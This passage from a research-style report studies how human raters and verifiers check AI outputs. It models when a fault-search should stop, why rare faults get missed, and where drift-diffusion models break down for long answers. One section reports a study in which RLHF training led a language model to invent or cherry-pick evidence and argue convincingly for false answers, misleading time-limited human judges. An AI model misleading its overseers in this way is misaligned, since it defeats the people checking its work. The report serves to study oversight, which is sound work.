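The memory tests may also overestimate how much comprehension raters lose by reading fast, because raters usually still have both answers in front of them when they choose. A rater who remembers that one answer gave a different date can go back and check. However, raters usually read on a screen, and Brysbaert notes that people understand slightly less on screens than on paper, though they read at about the same speed.

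Looking back doesn't help with an error the rater has no reason to suspect. A missing caveat is particularly hard to notice because no passage contains it. If an answer recommends ibuprofen without warning people who have kidney disease, a skimmer can't tell whether the warning is absent or was in a paragraph they skipped. Searching the page for "kidney" would settle this in seconds, but only a rater who already knew about the risk would think to do it.

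## When a verifier who has found no fault should stop

A rater comparing two answers can use almost any part of them, because most passages add some evidence about which is better. A verifier is looking for a fault that may not exist. One clear fault, such as an invented citation, is enough to reject the output and end the search. A verifier who has found nothing can never be sure that the output is sound, and has to decide when to stop looking.

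### The chance that a fault remains

Suppose that a share $\pi$ of AI outputs contain a fault. If there is one, the verifier finds it within $t$ minutes with probability

$$F(t)=r\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the share of faults that this person could ever find, and $\tau$ is the average time it takes to find one of those. The exponential curve comes from search theory, which Koopman developed in the 1940s. It describes someone who looks steadily with no idea where the fault might be. If the verifier has found nothing by time $t$, the chance that the output still contains a fault is

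$$P(\text{fault remains})=\frac{\pi(1-F)}{1-\pi F}$$

The numerator is the share of outputs with a fault that the verifier has missed. The denominator is the share in which the verifier has found nothing. The table shows the result when half of all outputs are faulty and $\tau$ is three minutes (calculated from the formula):

| Time spent without finding a fault | Every fault is findable ($r=1$) | Half are findable ($r=0.5$) |
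|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 3 minutes | 27% | 41% |
| 6 minutes | 12% | 36% |
| 12 minutes | 2% | 34% |
| No limit | 0% | 33% |

If the verifier can find only half of the faults, the risk never falls below 33%, however long they search. In general, this floor is $\pi(1-r)/(1-\pi r)$.

A verifier can miss a fault however long they look, because they lack the knowledge to recognise it or are looking in the wrong place. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had an agent order a pizza, and it also tried to add garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Spending longer on the log would not have revealed the mismatch. Finding such faults requires another source or another person.

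A company could estimate $r$ by showing the same planted faults to the same verifiers twice. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, did this with people looking for a letter T among Ls. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the shares of targets missed on each showing, and $P_{12}$ is the share missed both times, the share that a person will always miss is

$$d=\frac{P_{12}-P_1P_2}{1-P_1-P_2+P_{12}}$$

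For example, a verifier might miss 30% of faults on each check and 20% on both checks. If all misses were random, the verifier would miss only 9% on both. The formula gives $d=0.18$, so $r$ is about 0.82. When the letters were clear, nearly all misses were random. When some were faint against a noisy background, people repeatedly missed some of the same targets.

Some of these repeated misses are avoidable. In a second paper titled *Errors in visual search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025) put a box around every letter, without showing which one was the target, a T. People then missed fewer of the faintest targets, mainly because they looked at places they would otherwise have skipped. Marking every factual claim in an AI answer might help in the same way, but only with faults the verifier would recognise.

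### When another minute stops being worthwhile

A verifier should stop when the expected value of what another minute of checking might uncover falls below the value of what they give up by spending that minute. What they give up includes what they could earn by moving on to other outputs, as in the reward-rate calculations.

Suppose that finding a fault saves 60 minutes of trouble later. If $p$ is the chance that a findable fault remains, the chance of finding it in the next minute is roughly $p/\tau$. With $\tau=3$, the next minute is worth about $60\times p/3$, or $20p$ minutes. It stops being worthwhile when $p$ falls to 5%. The table shows when that happens if every fault is findable (calculated from the model):

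| Outputs with a fault | Best time to stop | Faults missed | Accepted outputs with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.8 minutes | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 4.7 minutes | 21% | 5% |
| 10% | 2.2 minutes | 47% | 5% |
| 5% | 0 minutes | 100% | 5% |

As faults become rarer, a verifier who follows this rule searches for less time and misses a larger share of them, so a rising miss rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the right search time depends heavily on how much harm a fault does. If each fault wasted 600 minutes instead of 60, the verifier should search for about seven minutes even when only 5% of outputs were faulty.

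Under the rule, less able verifiers should stop sooner. If half of all outputs are faulty and the verifier can find only half of the faults, the best time to stop is 5.5 minutes instead of 8.8. There is then a 37% chance that a fault remains, but more searching by the same person would do little to reduce it.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) analyses a similar problem in which the verifier decides in advance how long to check a draft. In the main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that level, 0.85% of all drafts still go out with an error after checking, so a better AI shortens the checking but doesn't make the finished work more accurate.

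That result assumes the verifier could eventually find every error. If the verifier could only ever find half of them, 5.85% of drafts would go out with an error when the AI made errors in 10% of drafts, and 1.85% would when it made errors in 2% (calculated by adding $r$ to Lijo's model). A better AI would then improve the finished work, mostly by making fewer of the errors that the verifier can't find.

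Trusting the AI too much does more harm than trusting it too little. In the same example, a verifier who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft at first, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors cause trouble. A verifier who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only seven minutes. Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. When he told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The experiment included no human verifiers.

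### How people search for rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people looking for target objects on a screen were much more likely to miss them when the targets were rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rare has raised miss rates in such experiments from 10% to 30 or 40%.

In a 2010 study, Wolfe and Van Wert gradually lowered the share of displays containing a target from 100% to zero and then raised it back to 100%, over 1,000 displays. People's miss rates and the time they spent before answering "absent" followed the change with a delay. If verifiers adjust as slowly, they will check too little for a while after an AI starts making more mistakes, for instance because users start asking it harder questions.

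Wolfe and Van Wert explained the results with two thresholds. One determines how long a person searches before giving up, and the other determines how much evidence they need before calling something a target. When targets are rare, people give up sooner and demand more evidence. In the model above, giving up sooner reduces $t$, and demanding more evidence reduces $r$ because a verifier who sees an odd figure may assume it is probably right.

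Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but rarity didn't reliably change how well they could tell targets from other things. Smaller studies found larger effects, so the true average effect is probably smaller.

People can miss targets because they are rare, even when there is nothing to search. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students judged whether single white blood cells were cancerous. When the students knew that 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because a majority vote amplifies any error that most people make.

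A company that has several people check each output could instead recheck an output whenever any one of them reports a fault. If each of three verifiers independently missed 51.1% of faults, all three would miss a given fault only 13% of the time. That figure would be higher if some faults were hard for everyone to spot. The company would also have to deal with more false alarms.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which expert mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. In North American screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

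People are also more likely to miss kinds of target that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes Mitroff and Biggs's study of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A verifier who often corrects an AI's arithmetic might therefore still miss the first court case it invents.

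People also learn when to quit from how quickly they usually succeed. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, researchers secretly inserted the target while people were searching. When it appeared early, people gave up over three seconds (25%) sooner on displays without a target. Verifiers could make a similar mistake, because they only know how long it took to find the faults they found. If those faults are mostly obvious, they will underestimate $\tau$ and stop too early.

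### Faults that come after the first

If a verifier only accepts or rejects an output, a second fault doesn't change the decision, but it does matter when the verifier corrects the first fault and then approves the rest.

Radiologists noticed in the 1960s that finding one abnormality made them more likely to miss another in the same image. They called this "satisfaction of search" because they thought people felt satisfied and stopped looking. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, write that nobody tested this explanation for about 30 years. When researchers did test it, they found that radiologists spent as long on X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one. Many psychologists now think that keeping the first target in mind uses up memory needed to find the next. But a recent study, *Satisfaction of search*, found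 that people who missed a second target tended to stop early, so both explanations may be partly right.

A verifier who finds a first fault should often search for longer. Suppose that an AI writes half of its reports carefully, with a 5% chance of an error in each section, and half carelessly, with a 40% chance. Before the verifier starts reading, the chance of an error in any section is 22.5%. After the verifier finds an error in one section, the chance for each of the others rises to 36%, because the report is probably one of the careless ones.

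*Why we still miss breast cancers* advises radiologists to survey the whole image before concentrating on the main finding. A verifier could similarly note the first error and finish checking before starting on corrections.

### Checking AI work that is usually right

If verifiers behave like people in these experiments, then as an AI improves they will spend less time on each output and need stronger evidence before they call something wrong. They will then miss a larger share of the remaining faults, even if the total number of missed faults falls.

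People who use AI describe something similar. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile. One participant checked a few functions an agent had written, then carried on without reading the rest of the code. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey of 1,503 people. Many respondents said they check what AI tells them, but that doesn't show how thoroughly they check or when they stop.

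In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. About a quarter of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors (55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. With the same ability to detect errors but no bias towards accepting ratings, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and objected to 29% of the correct ratings (calculated from $d'$). The results fit the prediction but don't test it, because no comparison group saw errors more often. Searches for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that both varied how often an AI was wrong and measured how long people spent checking it.

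One reason to doubt the prediction is that most of the evidence comes from images, which people can take in quickly and believe they have searched when they haven't. A verifier has to scroll, open sources and follow an argument. In *No stone unturned* (Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues, 2026), people rotated virtual cubes to look for a T on their sides. They missed more targets when 10% of the displays had one than when 50% did. But they searched just as long, and on displays without a target they uncovered about 95% of the surfaces in both cases. In over 90% of misses, the T had been visible. Verifiers might likewise open every source and still overlook the sentence that contradicts the AI's claim. Each display had at most eight cubes, though, and people may be less thorough with a 40-page report.

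Caruso and colleagues found that the rarity of targets had a stronger effect when people learned after every display whether they had been right. Verifiers seldom find out what they missed, so rarity may affect them less. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even broadened their idea of what counted as a target when targets became rare. A verifier might similarly start to reject good outputs over trivial wording issues.

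Experts could also protect themselves by working through a list of claims and stopping when it is finished, instead of when the search starts to feel pointless. But a list won't help with a fault that the verifier can't recognise. Expertise alone may not be enough either, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how strongly rarity affected them.

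*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether people still catch them. Planted errors also make faults more common, which might keep verifiers alert. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also caused more false alarms. Epping and colleagues studied a medical labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous, and found that people missed fewer of these when half of the separate feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did.

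If 5% of an AI's outputs were faulty, a company would have to plant errors in about 16% of the sound ones to raise the share of faulty outputs to 20%, and in 47% to raise it to half. The planted errors should also be as hard to find as real ones. If they were easier, verifiers could learn to expect to find errors quickly and give up sooner on everything else.

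## Where judging long AI text departs from the models

Most of the predictions about raters and verifiers come from experiments with dots, letters or single sentences. How well they carry over to long AI text depends on how well the models' assumptions hold there. Theisen, Lerche and colleagues (2020), in *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, list four assumptions of the drift-diffusion model: people gather evidence continuously, they decide in a single stage, quantities such as the drift rate stay constant during the decision, and responses are fast. The basic model also treats each new piece of evidence as independent of the earlier ones, and measuring accuracy requires that one answer be right.

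### From one second to seven minutes

Ratcliff and others have repeatedly advised using the diffusion model only for tasks that take up to about 1.5 seconds on average. The raters whom CH-Wang and colleagues timed took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, about 280 times that limit.

Lerche (2016), in *Parameter Estimation in Diffusion Modeling*, calls the limit on decision time arbitrary and knows of no empirical finding that justifies it. The worry behind the limit is that slow decisions have several stages with different drift rates. Her example is judging whether a person is likeable from a list of adjectives. Some adjectives are clear, but others are ambiguous, such as "pious", which might first bring to mind a kind friend and then a religious fanatic. A chain of diffusion processes, one for each adjective, would describe this judgment better than a single one.

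In 2017, Lerche and Andreas Voss published a test of the model on a slow task. People saw eight rectangles, half with blue borders and half with red, and took 7.43 seconds on average to judge which colour covered the larger total area. They used different strategies, such as pairing off rectangles of similar size, and some probably started again to check their answer. The researchers varied the difficulty to change the drift rate, asked for speed or accuracy to change the threshold, required three key presses instead of one to change the non-decision time, and made the payoffs unequal to change the starting point. The first three changes worked about as well as they do in fast tasks. The unequal payoffs changed the drift rate instead, but another team had found the same in a fast task, so slowness may not be the reason.

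Lerche, von Krause and colleagues (2020) ran a broader test, which is included in von Krause's doctoral thesis (2021), *Using the diffusion model to study individual differences*. They gave 125 people nine fast tasks, averaging about 0.7 seconds, and nine slow ones, averaging 3.3 seconds. Some of the slow tasks involved reading, such as judging whether scattered words could form a true statement. For each task, they simulated 1,000 data sets from the model and counted how many of the real data sets fitted worse than 99% of the simulated ones. The share was 1.1% for both fast and slow tasks, close to the 1% expected if the model were exactly right.

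A drift-rate factor common to all the tasks correlated at 0.45 with general intelligence, and a factor specific to the slow tasks correlated at 0.68. This suggests that drift rates in slow tasks measure a real ability. But each person made only 100 judgments per task, so small departures from the model would have been hard to detect.

Lerche and colleagues suggest that a constant drift rate can work even when a decision has many parts, because unusually high or low drift rates in individual parts average out. They also cite a 2002 simulation in which the drift rate rose during each decision and a model with a constant drift rate still performed well.

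These results weaken the case for a strict 1.5-second limit, but they come from decisions far shorter than seven minutes. CH-Wang's raters took 56 times as long as the people judging rectangles, and Lerche proposed tasks of up to 30 seconds as a next step. At 419 seconds per pair, 100 judgments would take one rater nearly 12 hours. Long decision times alone don't necessarily invalidate the model, because its equation works in any unit of time. The model's reliance on averaging is a bigger weakness. Averaging should work for clarity or tone, which show in every paragraph, but not when one sentence outweighs all the others.

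### When one sentence decides

Suppose two answers seem equally good until the rater reaches a serious error in one of them, which settles the choice at once. Before that, the drift rate is zero, and only noise can carry the evidence to a threshold. The table shows how often the rater chooses correctly (calculated from the drift-diffusion model):

| When the rater would reach the error | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 |
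|---|---|---|
| 0.25 units of time | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 1 unit | 69% | 95% |
| 2 units | 55% | 84% |

In this example, choices made before the rater reaches the error are right half the time, and choices made after it are always right. Slow choices are more accurate than quick ones here, whereas they are less accurate when they are mostly about hard items. A model with a constant drift rate can't produce this jump in accuracy. If a company fitted one anyway, a rater who happened to get answers with late errors would look less able than a colleague who got answers with early ones.

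One possible repair is a Lévy-flight model, in which the evidence sometimes makes a large leap instead of always moving in small steps. *Investigating the potential psychological significance of the alpha parameter* examines such a model using data from quick tasks such as telling words from non-words. The leaps in this model are part of the noise, so they can favour either answer, whereas a wrong dose counts against the answer that contains it, at least for a rater who recognises the error. A model for raters would need to tie the leap to the moment the rater reads the dose, which requires a record of their reading.

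A text contains a limited amount of evidence, so a higher threshold can't help a rater who has read everything and is still undecided, unless they find new evidence by rereading or looking something up.

### Reading time and decision time

Raters weigh the evidence as they read an item, and may already lean towards one answer by the second paragraph. Subtracting all the reading time would therefore remove part of the decision time.

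Subtracting a constant for reading time does not work either, because people read at different speeds. Suppose the two answers in a 419-second judgment total 800 words. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, one reading takes 202 seconds and leaves 217 for everything else. The remainder would be 145 seconds for someone who reads 175 words a minute and 259 seconds for someone who reads 300. The faster reader would seem to deliberate for almost twice as long, although both took the same total time.

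Asking people to be accurate typically lengthens their estimated non-decision time (Lerche and Voss, 2018), so a careful rater may read each sentence more slowly and also want more evidence before deciding. In the rectangle task, the extra key presses probably added a similar delay to every trial, so the model could separate that delay from decision time. Reading time varies by text and reader, which may partly explain why response times were such a poor guide to preference strength in MultiPref.

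Breaks are another problem. CH-Wang and colleagues excluded times far from the median to reduce the effect of interruptions. This is sensible for estimating an average, but in a decision model it could also discard the longest deliberations, which carry much of the information about drift rate and threshold.

### Three ways to repair the model

A writer puts sentences in a deliberate order, many of them depend on one another, and the reader chooses which ones to look at, whereas an experimenter can make a display of dots random.

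Attention-weighted models deal with the reader's choice of what to look at. Krajbich and colleagues used one for the food choices described earlier. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the values a rater sees in two answers, and let $\theta$, between 0 and 1, be the weight of the answer they aren't looking at. The drift rate is then

$$r_A-\theta r_B \text{ while looking at A} \qquad\qquad \theta r_A-r_B \text{ while looking at B}$$

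If $r_A=3$, $r_B=2$ and $\theta=0.3$, the evidence moves towards A at 2.4 while the rater looks at A and towards B at 1.1 while they look at B. With equal time on each, the average is 0.65 towards A. If the rater spends 70% of the time on B, the average is 0.05 towards B, so the preference for A disappears. A longer answer usually gets more time, so this model can explain a preference for length without assuming that raters are hurrying. It also predicts that extra length makes raters less likely to choose an answer when both answers are bad enough to have negative values.

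Raters in PreferRead returned more often to the answer they chose, which fits this model, but they may have returned because they already preferred it. The model also suits choices between foods better than choices between texts, because a snack looks the same at every glance, while each new paragraph can change what the rater thinks of an answer.

In multi-stage models, each passage has its own drift rate. Suppose a rater spends one unit of time reading an AI's argument for a wrong answer, with a drift rate of 0.5 towards that answer, and then, if still undecided, opens a source that contradicts it. With a threshold of 1, about two-thirds of such raters decide before opening the source, and 73% of those choose wrongly. With a threshold of 2, only 13% decide before opening it (calculated from the drift-diffusion model). Caution helps here even though the early evidence is misleading, because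 better evidence comes later.

This model is the closest match to long text, but it is hard to fit because an answer with ten passages needs ten drift rates, and each judgment supplies only one choice and one response time. A company could ask other people which answer each passage favours and use their replies to set the drift rates. Without some such measurement, the model could fit almost any result.

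Castillo and colleagues describe a model of confidence with autocorrelated sampling, in which each sample of evidence tends to resemble the one before it. Their simulations still show a speed–accuracy trade-off, since requiring a larger lead in evidence for one option makes choices slower and more accurate.

Raters need more time to reach the same accuracy when pieces of evidence are correlated. If each piece has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, and the correlation halves with each further step, a long series carries only as much information as a third as many independent pieces. In the drift-diffusion model, this is roughly equivalent to tripling the variance of the noise. A rater with a drift rate and threshold of 1 would then be right 66% of the time instead of 88%. By the model's formulas, getting back to 88% with the larger noise would require a threshold of 3 and three times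 the original decision time. A rater who took the pieces to be independent would also be too confident.

The sampling model can explain why first impressions persist, because sampling may start near an initial value and stop before moving far from it. But it has no usable formula for the probability of a set of responses, so researchers have to fit it by repeated simulation. It also doesn't represent the text's content or the order in which that content appears.

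An attention-weighted model seems the most practical choice for short answers when there are records of where raters look. For long reports, a multi-stage model with each passage measured separately would be better, and it could also treat pieces of evidence as dependent on each other. Researchers would still have to test both models against raters' choices and response times, and the basic model might predict them nearly as well.

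### Preferences that change

In perceptual experiments where people judge which way dots are moving, the experimenter knows the correct answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the only standard for a correct choice was the person's own preference. People compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, written with or without personal information about them, and chose the one they would rather receive.

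Ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later and made the same choice 68% of the time overall, as noted earlier. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". By the formula used earlier for repeated pairs, they would pick their usual favourite about 85% of the time in the "much better" comparisons and 71% in the "slightly better" ones. If the threshold is the same for both, these rates imply a drift rate about twice as high for "much better". This fits the idea that a stronger preference means a higher drift rate, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

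The drift-diffusion model attributes reversals in a rater's choices to noise, but people may also change their minds about what they want. A detailed answer can seem helpful on Monday and tiring on Thursday. If preferences reversed on 15% of pairs between sessions, a rater with no noise would repeat only 85% of choices, however long they read. Three equally spaced sessions could distinguish the two explanations. If noise alone caused the reversals, choices in the first and third sessions would agree as often as those in the first and second, whereas shifting preferences would make them agree less often.

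Many comparisons also end in a tie. In the main part of the study, people called the two answers about the same in 148 of 821 judgments (18%). A model with two thresholds cannot produce a tie. Researchers could add a rule that the person declares a tie if the evidence is still balanced after a certain time, but they would also have to estimate that time.

### When the text points the wrong way

A persuasive error, like the invented study mentioned earlier, can give an item a negative drift rate, and more caution then makes raters less accurate. With a drift rate of −0.5, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 lowers accuracy from 27% to 12% and increases the mean decision time from 0.92 to 3.05. A majority vote of five independent raters with a threshold of 1 would also be right only 12% of the time (calculated from the drift-diffusion model).

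A company may not notice that more careful rating produces more errors on misleading items, because overall accuracy can still rise. Suppose that 80% of items have a drift rate of 0.5 and the other 20% are misleading, with a drift rate of −0.5. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 increases overall accuracy from 64% to 73%, but the misleading items' share of all errors rises from 40% to 65%. A reward model learns errors on these items most easily because careful raters make them consistently.

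Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training could produce such errors. They had a small Llama 2 model read long passages, choose between two answers to a question, and argue for its choice. They then trained it using a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments. Thirty-five people, who could consult the passage, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. Their error rate was 42.9% before the training and 58.5% after it, higher than the 50% expected from guessing. With a reward model based on general chat preferences, the error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. In a programming task with a ten-minute limit, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

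The model had hardly become more accurate, but people approved of its output more often. It had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. Its programs more often passed the simple tests people wrote to check them, even when partly wrong.

The three-minute time limit probably mattered. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take about 16 minutes to read at an average speed. People could read less than a fifth of a passage in the time they had, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The correct answers came from groups of people who had no time limit, which suggests that the passages themselves supported those answers. This resembles the multi-stage example, where a higher threshold helps because the rater gets as far as checking the source. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit,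 so we can't tell from their results whether more time would have reduced the errors.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training made these models mislead people, but not the finding that judges given three minutes with these outputs were wrong more often than right. A limited search found no other direct follow-up from 2025 or 2026.

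A biased starting point can push the error rate above 50% even when the drift rate is positive. Suppose a verifier checks a faulty output with a drift rate of 0.5 towards "reject", but starts halfway to "accept" because most outputs are good. With a threshold of 1, the verifier wrongly accepts the output 54% of the time. With a threshold of 2 and the same starting point, this falls to 21%. Now suppose the output is misleading, so the drift rate is 0.5 towards "accept", and the verifier starts unbiased. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 then increases wrong acceptances from 73% to 88% (all figures calculated from the drift-diffusion model).

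A company could therefore give verifiers more time on the kinds of planted fault they miss most often. If they then miss fewer, they were probably missing them because they leaned toward a verdict early or because the evidence came late. If they miss as many or more, they need a different source of evidence, such as the original document or a colleague who knows the subject.

### Which predictions carry over

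The table applies these tests to the main predictions for raters and verifiers:

| Prediction | Does it carry over to long AI text? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People who stop earlier make more mistakes | Probably, if later text gives them useful evidence | The trade-off appears in many short tasks, and Lerche and Voss found it in one of about seven seconds. Direct tests with AI answers are lacking. |
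| More caution always improves accuracy | No | Caution does harm when the drift rate is negative. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study were wrong 58.5% of the time, but nobody varied their caution. |
| Accuracy rises smoothly with time | Only when quality shows throughout the text | One decisive sentence produces a jump, according to the calculations above. |
| The drift rate measures ability | Partly | It was related to intelligence in tasks of about three seconds. In long text, it also depends on where the evidence is and what the rater reads. |
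| Asking for speed or accuracy changes only the threshold | Unlikely | Non-decision time usually changes too, as Lerche and Voss note, and reading gives it more room to change. |
| Stronger preferences lead to faster choices | Not shown for long answers | In *ResponseRank*, response times from MultiPref worked no better than random numbers for training reward models. |
| Stronger preferences are more consistent | Probably | People repeated 74% of "much better" choices and 59% of "slightly better" ones in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a small sample. |
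| The threshold falls during a long decision | Unknown | The evidence is mixed and comes from decisions that took a few seconds at most. |
| Verifiers miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare | Probably | Many visual search experiments show this, but no study found had varied how often an AI was wrong and timed people's checking. |
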